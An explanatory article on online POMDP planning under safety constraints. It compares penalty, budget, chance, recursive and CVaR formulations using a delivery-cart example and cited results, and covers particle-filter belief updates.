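# Sampling-based online POMDP planners and how they handle safety constraints

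## Planning online when the true state is hidden

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a mathematical model of an agent that must choose actions without seeing the true state of the world. At each step, the agent's action can change the hidden state, and the agent receives a reward and an observation. The observation, usually a noisy sensor reading, gives partial evidence of the new state. A solution is a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected total reward. The model dates from work by Karl Johan Åström in 1965, and Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought techniques for solving it from operations research into artificial intelligence.

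Many applications of POMDPs are in robotics. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs) and Robotics* (Kurniawati, 2021) gives the examples of an underwater vehicle that has to reach a goal without knowing the currents, and a robot that has to pick up an oil container without knowing how full it is. Such problems were too hard to solve when most benchmark problems had fewer than 30 states and the best algorithms still took hours on them. Sampling made problems like the robotics examples practical to solve. Sampling-based online planners, such as POMCP and DESPOT, simulate many possible futures from a set of guessed states and use the results to pick the next action. *DESPOT* (Ye, Somani and colleagues, 2016) reports running the planner in real time on a golf cart driving itself among pedestrians.

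A planner that maximises only reward will choose a dangerous action whenever the reward is high enough. Engineers therefore add a safety requirement, such as a limit on a vehicle's probability of collision in a crowd, and need a way to enforce it during the search.

### The parts of the model

In their survey of the field, Ross, Pineau and colleagues (2014), in *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs*, define a POMDP by six things, to which the discount factor adds a seventh:

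- S, the set of states. A state should capture everything about the world that bears on the decision.
- A, the set of actions.
- Z, the set of observations.
- T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.
- O(s′, a, z), the probability of observing z when action a has led to state s′.
- R(s, a), the reward for taking action a in state s.
- γ, the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives t steps from now counts for γ^t of its face value.

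The agent tries to maximize the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ⋯. With γ = 0.95, a reward 14 steps away counts a little under half as much as an immediate one.

The POMDP model does not separate actions that change the world from actions that gather information. Kaelbling and colleagues consider this important because actions generally do both. For example, a robot that stops to ask for directions loses time, and one that drives forward can discover a dead end by crashing into it.

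### A cart and a corridor

A delivery cart has to get past a corridor that a pallet may be blocking. The corridor is either clear or blocked, it stays that way for the whole task, and the probability that it is blocked is 0.2. There is no discounting (γ = 1). The cart has three actions:

| Action | Reward | Cost | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| GO | 10 | 1 if the corridor is blocked (a collision), otherwise 0 | The task ends |
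| DETOUR | 4 | 0 | The task ends |
| LOOK | −1 | 0 | A reading, "clear" or "blocked", correct with probability 0.85; available once |

LOOK is similar to listening in the well-known Tiger problem, which Kaelbling and colleagues work through at length. An agent stands before two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize. Opening the prize door gives a reward of 10, opening the tiger's door gives −100, and listening gives −1 and identifies the tiger's side with probability 0.85. An agent that starts out completely uncertain does best in the long run by listening until it has heard the tiger on one side two more times than on the other. If listening is only 65% reliable, the required margin rises to five.

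The Tiger problem includes danger in the reward, as −100, while the cart problem tracks it as a separate cost. A collision adds 1 to the cost and leaves the reward of 10 unchanged.

### From history to belief

Since the agent cannot see the state, all it has to go on is its history, the sequence of actions taken and observations received so far. Histories get long. Fortunately the agent can replace the history with a belief, which is the probability distribution over states given that history:

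b(s) = Pr(state is s | history)

"Belief" is a technical term here. For the cart, it is a single number, the probability that the corridor is blocked. The belief is a sufficient statistic, which means that once the agent has computed it correctly, no further detail about the past would improve its predictions or choice of action.

After an action a and an observation z, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new one, b′:

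b′(s′) = O(s′, a, z) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(z | b, a)

The sum combines the old belief with the transition probabilities to give the probability of each possible current state before the observation is taken into account. Multiplying by O then gives more weight to the states that make the actual observation z likely. The denominator, the overall probability of seeing z, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

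The corridor does not change, so only the reading affects the cart's belief. The probability that the corridor is clear and the reading is right is 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.68, and the probability that the corridor is blocked and the reading is wrong is 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03. A "clear" reading therefore has probability 0.71, and the chance of blockage after one is 0.03 / 0.71, or 4.2%. A "blocked" reading has probability 0.29, with 0.17 from true alarms and 0.12 from false ones, so the chance of blockage after one is 0.17 / 0.29, or 58.6%.

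Although the sensor is right 85% of the time, about 41% of its alarms are false, because clear corridors are four times as common as blocked ones. The two new beliefs, weighted by how often each occurs, average back to 0.2. Looking sorts the cases into a safer group and a riskier one without moving the pallet, so any gain in safety comes from acting differently in the two groups.

The transition term matters when the state changes. Kaelbling and colleagues put a robot in a row of four cells. The third is the goal, and the other three look identical. The robot is equally likely to start in any of those three. It tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise sends it west, and does not see the goal. The probabilities for cells one, two and four become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After another move east without seeing the goal, they are 0.10, 0.164 and 0.736. The robot is now fairly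 sure that it is in the last cell, even though every observation so far has been the same.

### The belief tree and its size

To choose an action, a planner can lay out everything that might happen next. The current belief is the root of a tree. One branch leaves it for each action, and each of these splits again for each observation, arriving at the belief that Bayes' rule gives for that pair. This is the belief tree. Values then flow from the leaves back to the root by Bellman's equation:

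V(b) = maxₐ [ Σₛ b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σ_z Pr(z | b, a) V(b′) ]

The value of a belief is the value of its best action, and the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the average value of the beliefs it may lead to.

The cart's tree is small enough to solve by hand. After either reading, GO earns 10 and DETOUR earns 4, so LOOK is worth −1 + 0.71 × 10 + 0.29 × 10 = 9, while going at once is worth 10. A planner that counts only reward therefore sends the cart straight down the corridor, where it hits the pallet one time in five. The reading has no value to such a planner because the reward never depends on the hidden state. *Anytime Incremental ρPOMDP Planning in Continuous Spaces* (Benchetrit, Lev-Yehudi and colleagues, 2025) addresses a variant, the ρPOMDP, in which the reward may depend on the belief itself, so reducing uncertainty can earn reward directly. The cart's reward has no such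 term, so any reason to look has to come from the cost.

For larger problems, the full tree is too big to store. Each extra step multiplies the number of beliefs by |A||Z|, the number of actions times the number of observations, so a tree of depth D has on the order of (|A||Z|)^D nodes. RockSample is a standard test in which a robot on a grid collects rocks, with only a noisy sensor to tell good ones from bad. The version with a 15 × 15 grid and 15 rocks has 20 actions and 3 observations, so its tree has about 6 × 10¹⁷ nodes at depth 10. Laser Tag, in which a robot hunts a fleeing target, has only 5 actions but about 1.5 million possible laser readings, so its tree has more than 5 × 10¹³ nodes at depth 2.

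Searching deeper tightens the error bound, but the tree grows quickly. Ross and colleagues show that if the value estimates at the leaves are off by at most ε, a search of depth D is off by at most γ^D ε at the root. With γ = 0.95, each further step tightens this bound by 5%, but in the RockSample problem it also makes the tree 60 times larger.

*Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs* (Pineau, Gordon and Thrun, 2011) distinguishes two reasons POMDPs are hard to solve. The curse of dimensionality is that beliefs over n states occupy a continuous space of n − 1 dimensions. The curse of history is that the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the planning horizon. A problem can suffer badly from one and hardly at all from the other. Laser Tag, for example, has only 5,830 states but suffers badly from the curse of history.

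Planning with a hidden state is probably intractable in the worst case. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that exact planning is PSPACE-hard, and therefore at least as hard as every problem in NP. Approximate planning is hard too. Real problems may be easier. In *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026) prove that planning gets easier when, in every state, a guess based on a single observation is right with probability at least ρ. (A reading like LOOK's has ρ = 0.85.) Over a long enough run of recent steps, at least one guess was almost certainly right, so a planner can use just those steps and a probability distribution over when the last right guess occurred. The running time still grows faster than any polynomial, with an exponent that rises with the logarithm of the horizon. The result therefore shows which problems are tractable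 in principle, but the method is too slow for a robot that has only a second to plan.

### Planning beforehand or one action at a time

Before the agent moves, an offline solver computes a policy that covers every belief the agent may meet. Exact offline methods store the value function as a set of planes, one for each contingency plan worth keeping. In the worst case, each further step of horizon turns n planes into |A|·n^|Z|. For the Tiger problem that means 3, then 27, then 2,187, then more than 14 million. Most of these planes are useless, and discarding them helps a great deal (only five remain at the two-step horizon), but exact methods still become impractical at a few dozen states. Approximate methods that work on a sample of beliefs can solve much larger problems. According to Kurniawati, the pioneering method solved a problem with 870 states in about 50 hours.

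An online planner leaves the rest of the policy uncomputed and works out only the next action. It runs a loop:

1. Search the belief tree from the current belief until time runs out.
2. Execute the best action found at the root.
3. Receive the real observation.
4. Update the belief by Bayes' rule, or an approximation to it, and return to step 1. Some planners keep the part of the old tree that lies under the real observation, and continue from there.

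Most of these planners are anytime algorithms, meaning they can return a usable action whenever they are stopped and a better one if given more time.

You, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Graph Search*, compared the two approaches directly. Their offline solvers had between one and six hours, depending on the problem. The online planners had three seconds per step. SARSOP is a leading offline solver, POMCGS is the new offline method that the paper introduces, and the figures are average discounted rewards, so higher is better:

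| Problem | States | SARSOP (offline) | POMCGS (offline) | DESPOT (online) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RockSample, 7 × 7 grid, 8 rocks | 12,544 | 21.45 | 21.13 | 21.08 |
| RockSample, 11 × 11 grid, 11 rocks | 247,808 | 21.56 | 19.24 | 20.55 |
| RockSample, 15 × 15 grid, 15 rocks | 7,372,800 | could not run | 16.28 | 18.32 |
| Laser Tag | 5,830 | could not run | −19.42 | −9.14 |

On the smallest RockSample problem, the methods perform similarly. On the largest, SARSOP fails because the explicit model is too big to generate and store. Laser Tag is the worst case for POMCGS, which has to group the problem's 1.5 million possible readings in advance, while an online planner only has to handle the reading that arrives.

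Online planning also copes better with change. Ross and colleagues point out that a small change in the environment can force an offline solver to recompute its policy for hours or days, whereas an online planner uses the new model at its next step. But people can inspect and test a precomputed policy before anyone runs it, which matters for safety. An online planner builds its policy only as the agent acts, so safety requirements have to be part of the search itself.

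The other weakness is that most online planners do poorly on problems that need more than about 15 steps of lookahead, according to *Think Fast and Far* (Liang, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The planner in that paper handled problems of up to 3,000 steps by using very fast motion planning to propose whole sequences of actions. It solves an altered problem, with a penalty for straying from a reference policy, so the best solution it can find may not be the best for the original problem.

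### Why a simulator is enough

Everything in Bellman's equation except the maximum is an average, which a planner can estimate by sampling, so these planners don't need tables of T and O. They need only a simulator, also called a generative model, which takes a state and an action and returns one randomly drawn next state, observation and reward. For a safety requirement, it also returns a cost. POMCP, which Silver and Veness introduced in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*, treats the simulator as a black box, without using the probabilities inside it.

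A planner can estimate the collision risk of GO by drawing 1,000 states from the belief, running GO in each and averaging the costs. The estimate will be about 0.2, with a standard error of about 0.013. The error depends on the number of draws and the spread of the outcomes, so 1,000 draws would be just as precise if the corridor were part of a warehouse with 10¹⁸ states and the risk were still 0.2. Silver and Veness planned this way in problems with roughly 10¹⁸ and 10⁵⁶ states. Even one exact Bayes update is infeasible at that size, so the planner also approximates the belief with a set of sampled states, called particles.

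Sampling also makes the search tree smaller, because simulations visit only the observations they generate. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002) proved in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* that, when the state is fully observable, a planner can find near-optimal actions using a randomly sampled tree that covers a vanishing fraction of the full one.

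The theory requires more samples than a planner can draw in real time. Ross and colleagues note that far fewer samples usually give good rewards, but a good average reward does not rule out a rare collision, such as one that happens once in ten thousand runs. *Scalable Rao-Blackwellized Online Planning for High-Dimensional POMDPs* (2026) explains that estimates vary widely in high-dimensional problems, so a planner needs many more simulations to get consistent answers.

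More samples cannot correct a wrong simulator, either. If the cart's simulator starts with a 5% chance that the corridor is blocked when the true chance is 20%, a million simulations will estimate the risk of GO at very close to 0.05, but the cart will hit the pallet about 20% of the times it chooses GO.

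## Stating the safety requirement

Even with a correct simulator, a planner needs an exact rule for how much danger it may accept in return for reward. "The cart should rarely hit the pallet" is too loose, because it leaves open whether "rarely" means on average over all trips or after every sensor reading. The published ways of making it exact lead to different behaviour, even on a problem as small as the cart's. Three plans matter there:

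| Plan | Expected reward | Probability of a collision |
|---|---|---|
| GO at once | 10 | 20% |
| LOOK, then GO on "clear" and DETOUR on "blocked" (the LOOK plan) | 7.26 | 3% |
| DETOUR at once | 4 | 0 |

The LOOK plan loses 1 for taking the reading, then earns 10 with probability 0.71 and 4 with probability 0.29, so its expected reward is −1 + 7.1 + 1.16 = 7.26. It collides on the 3% of trips when the corridor is blocked but the sensor reports it as clear. Every other fixed plan is worse than at least one of these three. For example, looking and then going whatever the sensor reports earns 9 with the same 20% risk as going at once.

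### A penalty in the reward

The simplest method is to subtract danger from reward. The designer chooses a price λ, and the planner maximises

E[ Σₜ γ^t ( R(sₜ, aₜ) − λ C(sₜ, aₜ) ) ]

where C(s, a) is the cost of taking action a in state s. This is an ordinary POMDP with an altered reward, so Bellman's equation still holds and existing planners work on it unchanged. The −100 behind the tiger's door is a penalty of this kind.

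In the cart example, GO now has value 10 − 0.2λ, the LOOK plan 7.26 − 0.03λ and DETOUR 4. GO has the highest value when λ is below 2.74 / 0.17 = 16.1, the LOOK plan when λ is between 16.1 and 3.26 / 0.03 = 108.7, and DETOUR when λ is above 108.7.

Few people state a safety requirement as a penalty, though. Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues (2024) point out in *ConstrainedZero* that industries such as aviation and finance often set a target failure probability instead. A designer can tune λ until the risk is right, but the tuning doesn't carry over to new conditions. λ fixes how much reward the cart will give up to avoid a collision, and the resulting risk depends on the corridor. Suppose the designer chooses λ = 50, which gives the 3% plan. With the same λ, in a corridor that is blocked only 4% of the time, the cart goes through blind (8 against 7.63 for looking first), at a 4% risk. In a corridor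 that is blocked half the time, it always detours.

A penalty can enforce more kinds of safety limit if the planner adds the cost so far to the state. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) penalises runs whose accumulated cost breaks the limit. With a large enough penalty, the best policy for the altered problem also keeps expected cost within its limit. An infinite penalty forbids any run from breaking the limit, and other penalty designs reproduce limits on tail risk. Adding the cost enlarges the state space, since the same physical situation becomes a different state for each value of accumulated cost.

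### A budget for expected cost

A constrained POMDP keeps reward and cost apart. It adds a cost function and a budget ĉ to the ordinary model, and the task becomes

maximise V_R(b₀) subject to V_C(b₀) ≤ ĉ

Here b₀ is the starting belief, and V_R and V_C are the expected discounted reward and cost of following the policy from it. There can be several costs, each with its own budget. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Constrained POMDPs* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2018) introduced CC-POMCP, a planner for such problems that needs only a simulator. One of the paper's motivating examples is a rescue drone that should find as many targets as it can while avoiding threats to itself.

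If the cart's budget is 0.05, the LOOK plan stays within it at 0.03, while going blind exceeds it at 0.2. The best policy goes blind with probability p and otherwise follows the LOOK plan. Using the full budget requires 0.2p + 0.03(1 − p) = 0.05, so p = 0.02 / 0.17 ≈ 11.8%. This raises the expected reward from 7.26 to 7.58. The cart could instead use the rest of its budget by ignoring some of the "blocked" readings, but the expected reward would then be only 7.46.

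An ordinary POMDP always has an optimal fixed plan, but under a cost budget, tossing a coin to choose between two plans can beat every fixed plan that meets the budget. If we plot each plan with expected cost on the horizontal axis and expected reward on the vertical axis, a coin toss between two plans gives a point on the straight line between them, because both quantities are averages. The cart's three plans are at (0, 4), (0.03, 7.26) and (0.2, 10), and the best achievable reward for any budget lies on the two lines that join them. For a budget of 0.05, the best point is partway along the second line, where there is no fixed plan.

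The slopes of those two lines are 108.7 and 16.1, which are also the values of λ at which the penalised cart switches plans. This is why no fixed λ selects the mixture. Just below 16.1 the cart always goes without looking, and just above it the cart always looks. At exactly 16.1 both plans score 6.78, and so does every mixture of them, including mixtures that break the budget. The planner therefore needs both λ and a rule for choosing between the tied plans. As Lee and colleagues explain, the optimal policy chooses among the tied actions with probabilities that make the expected cost equal the budget. With K budgets, an optimal policy needs at most K such randomisations, so the cart, which has a single budget, has to randomise at only one belief.

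Lee and colleagues also write the problem as a linear program over y(b, a), the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action a at belief b. For the cart, the solution is:

- y(start, GO) = 0.118
- y(start, LOOK) = 0.882
- y("clear", GO) = 0.626
- y("blocked", DETOUR) = 0.256

Dividing each entry by the total for its belief gives the probability of taking that action at that belief. The program is usually intractable for larger problems because there can be infinitely many reachable beliefs.

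Randomising can also be optimal when the agent observes everything. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) give an example in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. An agent moves among three places, must spend at least a third of its time in each of two of them, and should otherwise be in the third as much as possible. Tossing a fair coin between the two available moves at every step is optimal, and no fixed weighting of the three goals is sure to produce a policy that meets the requirements. They therefore keep changing the weights while the agent runs. Their guarantee covers averages over one very long run, so it would not help a cart that makes a single trip.

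A safety officer might still object to the cart choosing at random. In 11.8% of trips, the cart drives without using its sensor and has a 20% risk of collision, although using the sensor would cut that risk to 3%. Those trips account for 47% of all its collisions. Restricting the cart to fixed plans would lower its reward by 0.32.

### A limit on the probability of failure

A chance constraint limits how often things go wrong. The designer lists the failures, a set F of state-action pairs, and sets a limit Δ:

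Pr( (sₜ, aₜ) ∈ F for some t | b₀ ) ≤ Δ

Moss and colleagues use this form, in which the left-hand side is called execution risk. Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016) had earlier derived execution risk systematically for POMDPs in *RAO*.

On the cart, a chance constraint of 0.05 is the same requirement as a budget of 0.05, since a collision costs 1 and ends the task, and there is no discounting. In other problems the two can differ. A budget counts every failure, so a vehicle that scrapes a wall five times in one run out of a hundred has an expected cost of 0.05 but a failure probability of only 0.01. Discounting makes a budget more permissive than a chance constraint. With γ = 0.95, a failure 14 steps away adds only 0.49 to the discounted cost, so a budget of 0.05 would allow it about 10% of the time. A designer who wants a budget to limit the probability of failure should leave the cost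 undiscounted.

Some costs are normal in small amounts, like battery use or wear. For these, the limit can apply to the total. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) requires

Pr( Σₜ γ^t c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ d ) ≥ 1 − δ

so that the total cost stays within d in all but a fraction δ of runs. Whether a run is in trouble then depends on everything it has spent so far, so the policy may need to remember more than the current state.

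### The same limit at every later belief

The LOOK plan's 3% risk is an average of a 4.2% risk after a "clear" reading and no risk after a "blocked" one. If the limit is 4%, the plan passes when judged from the start. But once the cart has read "clear" and is about to enter the corridor, its risk is 4.2%, which is over the limit.

The stricter requirement applies the limit at every belief that the policy can reach. With a limit of 0.05, the LOOK plan meets this requirement and is the best policy that doesn't choose actions at random, with a reward of 7.26. With a limit of 0.04, the plan violates the limit after "clear", so the cart has to detour for a reward of 4, which is 45% lower.

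In *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning*, Zhitnikov and Indelman (2023) argue that a chance constraint imposed only at the start pools together runs that pass through very different beliefs, so it can be satisfied even when some of those beliefs are dangerous. Imposing the constraint from every non-terminal belief, as Santana and colleagues do, fixes much of this problem. It does not settle how the limit should vary with depth in the tree, and Zhitnikov and Indelman think nobody has answered that question.

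One formulation of the safety requirement has two parameters. The first sets how safe each belief must be, and the second sets what share of future belief sequences may fall short of that standard. If the permitted share is zero, every future belief must meet the standard.

### When the best policy breaks its own limit

A budget set only at the start can also allow behaviour that nobody would want. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) describes a rover choosing between two tunnels with an expected cost budget of 5. Tunnel A has the higher reward but may be rocky, and driving over rocks damages the wheels at a cost of 10.

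In the two-step version of the problem, the rover can take a bypass at once, for a reward of 10 and a cost of 5. Otherwise it drives up to the tunnels and gets one of two equally likely readings. If it takes tunnel A whatever the reading, it earns 12. Its expected cost is 8 after a "rocky" reading and 2 after a "not rocky" one. The average is exactly 5, so always taking tunnel A is the optimal policy for the constrained POMDP.

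In half of its runs, then, the rover gets a "rocky" reading and still drives into tunnel A, where the expected cost is 8 and the limit is 5, even though another available route meets the limit. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction". They stress that the formulation is at fault and that solvers are correct to return this policy. Requiring a deterministic policy doesn't fix the problem, because the rover's policy is already deterministic.

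When a budget limits average cost, low-cost runs can offset high-cost ones. This is appropriate if the budget represents a repair bill spread over a large fleet, but not if it represents the most risk anyone should knowingly take in a given situation.

Bellman's equation also doesn't hold in this example. After a "rocky" reading, the rover can't tell whether tunnel A is acceptable without knowing how much of the budget it would have used after the other reading, so it can't solve the two branches separately. Replanning also lowers the reward. A rover that sets out for the tunnels expecting a reward of 12 will avoid tunnel A if it replans after a "rocky" reading with the budget still at 5. In the experiments, replanning at every step cut the average reward from 12.00 to 6.12, below the 10 it would have received by taking the bypass. *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent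 Online Belief Space Planning* (2024) makes a similar objection to planning without accounting for the constraint at later planning sessions.

To fix this, Ho and colleagues propose the recursively constrained POMDP, which requires, after every history h that the policy can reach,

W(h) + γ^t V_C(bₜ) ≤ ĉ

W(h) is the expected discounted cost incurred along that history, and V_C(bₜ) is the expected cost still to come. An agent can apply the rule by tracking an allowance d, which starts at ĉ and becomes (d − C(b, a)) / γ after each action. After a "rocky" reading, the rover has incurred no cost, so its allowance is still 5, and tunnel A's cost of 8 exceeds it. The best admissible policy is to take the bypass.

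This restores Bellman's equation, provided that the planner treats the belief and the allowance together as the state, since the belief alone is no longer enough to choose an action. The rule also removes the need for randomisation. If a policy randomises between two actions, the histories that follow each one must satisfy the rule, so both actions are admissible and the agent does at least as well by always taking the better one. The cart's mixture fails because going blind puts W at 0.2, four times the budget.

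Ho and colleagues tested the idea by comparing their solver, ARCS, with CGCP, a near-optimal solver for ordinary constrained POMDPs. Both had 300 seconds to compute a policy. The last column gives the share of CGCP's runs that broke the recursive rule; none of ARCS's runs did.

| Problem | Budget | Reward, ARCS | Reward, CGCP | CGCP runs that broke the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step rover | 5 | 10.00 | 12.00 | 51% |
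| Tiger, with a cost for listening | 3 | −5.75 | −1.69 | 75% |
| RockSample, 4 × 4 grid, 4 rocks | 1 | 6.52 | 10.43 | 51% |
| RockSample, 5 × 5 grid, 7 rocks | 1 | 11.77 | 11.98 | 41% |
| RockSample, 7 × 7 grid, 8 rocks | 1 | 6.61 | 10.78 | 36% |
| Tunnels (a larger rover problem) | 1 | 1.03 | 1.61 | 50% |

CGCP was not designed to satisfy the recursive rule, so the last column measures how far apart the two formulations are. The loss in reward ranges from 2% to nearly 40% on the RockSample problems. Some of that loss is probably due to the solver. When Ho and colleagues raised the budget so high that it no longer had any effect, ARCS still earned only 14.9 in 300 seconds on the 5 × 5 problem, where the unconstrained solver SARSOP earned 23.9.

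The formulation gives up reward and still limits only an expectation, so an unlucky run can exceed ĉ. It also counts past risks against the limit even when no harm resulted. A cart that has taken a 4% risk and come through unharmed has used 0.04 of its 0.05 limit, which leaves very little for the rest of a long task. ARCS works offline and may never terminate on some problems. On RockSample with an 11 × 11 grid, it found only a policy that drives straight to the exit.

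*Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) limits the expected future cost after every reachable history, regardless of past cost. Its model assumes a visible state, but the same condition can apply to beliefs. On the cart, this condition would again permit the coin toss. The 7.58 mixture meets a limit of 0.05 because its expected future cost is 0.05 at the start and 0.042 after a "clear" reading.

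They prove that a policy based only on the current state can be strictly worse than one that also uses the history, and that finding even a nearly optimal policy of the first kind is NP-hard. For policies that can use the history, they give a polynomial-time algorithm that comes close to the best reward and exceeds each limit by at most a small chosen amount. The algorithm summarises the history as a target for future reward and cost. Its running time is polynomial in the number of states, which can be very large in a belief tree.

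Ignoring past cost is risky for an online planner that replans from scratch at every step. If it is allowed a new 5% risk of failure at each of 20 decisions, its chance of at least one failure can reach 64%.

### Never failing at all

The strictest requirement, called almost-sure avoidance, is that the probability of failure is zero. In the cart example, only DETOUR meets it, because no reading can rule out a pallet completely. After any reading, a blocked corridor remains in the belief support, the set of states with non-zero probability. To enforce this requirement, a check that blocks unsafe actions needs to know only which states are possible, not how likely they are.

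That makes the rule simple to check, but it also rules out any risk, however small. If the sensor were right 99% of the time, looking first would earn 7.76 with a collision risk of 0.2%, and the rule would still require the detour, which earns 4. If the detour carried a one-in-a-million risk, no policy would satisfy the rule.

A large fixed penalty is an unreliable substitute. With the 85% sensor, any λ above 108.7 keeps the cart out of the corridor, but with the 99% sensor the threshold rises to 1,882. A designer who set λ = 200 and believed that collisions were impossible would find the cart using the corridor after the sensor upgrade.

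*Optimizing Expectation with Guarantees in POMDPs* also uses a hard requirement, meaning one that must hold on every run. This requirement applies to the run as a whole, whereas a ban on failure states applies to the states visited.

The cart's best policy under each requirement depends on the limit as follows:

| Requirement | Limit 0.05 | Limit 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget or chance constraint from the start | GO blind 11.8% of the time, otherwise the LOOK plan: 7.58 | GO blind 5.9% of the time, otherwise the LOOK plan: 7.42 |
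| The same, with no coin tosses | LOOK plan: 7.26 | LOOK plan: 7.26 |
| Limit on cost still to come, at every belief | GO blind 11.8% of the time, otherwise the LOOK plan: 7.58 | GO blind 6.8% of the time, otherwise LOOK, and GO after 94.7% of "clear" readings: 7.23 |
| Recursive constraint, with past cost counted | LOOK plan: 7.26 | DETOUR: 4 |
| Almost-sure avoidance | DETOUR: 4 | DETOUR: 4 |

Counting past cost lowers the cart's reward by only 0.32 when the limit is 0.05, but by 3.23 when it is 0.04. A cart that can choose actions at random can meet the 4% limit by detouring after about one "clear" reading in 19, which lowers the risk after a "clear" reading from 4.2% to exactly 4%. This does not seem to protect people in the corridor any better.

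### Limiting the worst cases

A limit on the probability of failure doesn't account for how severe each failure is. For example, two robots might each have an accident in 10% of runs. The first robot's accidents always have a cost of 10, while the second robot's have a cost of 10 in 8% of runs and 100 in 2%. Because the robots have accidents equally often, either both satisfy a given limit or neither does.

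Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, tells them apart. It is the average outcome within a chosen worst fraction α of cases. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost*, give the standard definition for a random cost X:

CVaR_α(X) = min over w of { w + E[ max(X − w, 0) ] / α }

The w that minimises the formula is the value at risk, the edge of the tail, and the second term adds the average overshoot beyond it. For continuous costs, the formula equals the average of X beyond that edge. With α = 0.1, the first robot has a CVaR of 10. The second has a CVaR of 28, because 80% of its worst tenth has a cost of 10 and 20% has a cost of 100. With α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average of X.

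A safety constraint can limit the CVaR at each belief. Zhitnikov and Indelman measure how far the robot would be outside the safe region in each possible state and require the CVaR of that distance to stay below a threshold. A belief that gives the robot a small chance of being deep inside an obstacle can then violate the constraint even if the overall probability of collision is acceptable.

In planning, it also matters which uncertainty CVaR covers. Pariente and Indelman compare three choices:

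- **The total over the whole run.** This captures the risk of a bad run, but the planner has to track the entire distribution of totals, which makes Bellman-style planning intractable.
- **The value of the next belief, at every step.** This makes the planner pessimistic about what it will learn. The error bound grows by a factor of 1/α per step, so with α = 0.1 and ten steps to go, the factor is ten billion.
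- **The immediate cost, over the states in the current belief.** This makes the planner pessimistic about where it is now, and it can still add up expected values in the usual way. An existing planner needs only a new cost calculation.

Pariente and Indelman propose the last of these and prove that its sampling error, given a set of particles, doesn't grow as α shrinks. The error from replacing the true belief with particles does grow, by a factor of 1/α. This is expected because, with 1,000 equally weighted particles and α = 0.01, the tail average uses only ten of them. The method puts CVaR in the objective rather than in a constraint, so it makes the planner more cautious without limiting how often a bad run may happen.

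## Tracking the hidden state with particles

All of these requirements depend on the belief. A planner that represents the belief only with particles needs a particle filter to replace them after every real step with a set that reflects the latest action and observation. An error in this update affects everything the planner does next. If none of the cart's particles has a pallet in the corridor, every simulation of GO ends without a collision, however many the planner runs.

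### Keeping only the states that match

The filter that Silver and Veness built into POMCP is unweighted, meaning that every particle counts the same. To build a new set of K particles, it repeats these steps:

1. Pick one of the old particles at random.
2. Run the simulator from that state with the real action, which gives a next state and a simulated observation.
3. If the simulated observation equals the real one, add the next state to the new set. Otherwise discard it.
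4. Stop when the new set has K particles.

This procedure applies Bayes' rule by sampling. A next state that produces the real observation 85% of the time passes step 3 85% of the time, which matches its factor in the exact formula. The particle set therefore approaches the true belief as K grows. The filter needs only a black-box simulator. POMCP stores particles in the nodes of its search tree, so it can reuse simulations from planning to represent the next belief.

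The filter runs K / Pr(z | b, a) simulations on average, so unlikely observations take more simulations. For 1,000 particles, the cart needs about 1,400 simulations after a "clear" reading and 3,400 after a "blocked" one. If Laser Tag's 1.5 million possible readings were equally likely, 1,000 particles would take 1.5 billion simulations. If no particle can produce the real observation, the loop never ends.

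With continuous observations, the filter always rejects every particle. If the cart's sensor returned a distance instead of a word, for example, the probability that a simulated distance exactly equaled the real one would be zero.

### Weighting every state

A weighted filter keeps all the simulated states and scores each one by how well it accounts for the observation. Corso, Bigeard and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Conditional Deep Generative Models for Belief State Planning*, describe the common version, the bootstrap filter:

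1. Move every particle to a next state sampled from the transition model.
2. Give each one the weight w = O(s′, a, z), the likelihood of the real observation in that state.
3. Draw N new particles from the set, with probabilities proportional to the weights. This is called resampling.

Suppose the cart has 1,000 particles, and the corridor is blocked in 200 of them. After a "clear" reading, each blocked particle has weight 0.15 and each clear one 0.85. The weights total 30 for the blocked particles and 680 for the clear ones, so the blocked share is 30 / 710, or 4.2%, which agrees with Bayes' rule. With a distance sensor, the weight would be the probability density of the measured distance, and no exact match would be needed.

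In exchange, the filter needs a formula for the likelihood, which a black-box simulator doesn't supply. The formula only has to be correct up to a constant factor, because resampling depends on relative weights. *VOiLA* (2026) takes advantage of this by learning an unnormalised likelihood for a robot's observations.

Noise-free observations cause a different problem, because the likelihood is zero for nearly every particle. Corso and colleagues studied a mining problem in which each borehole reveals the exact ore concentration at one point of a map. Their baseline filters model the reading as having Gaussian noise, which biases the belief, and the width of that noise strongly affects performance. Raising it from 0.05 to 0.1 increased one planner's average return from 3.37 to 6.10, with 10,000 particles in both cases.

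### How a set of particles runs out

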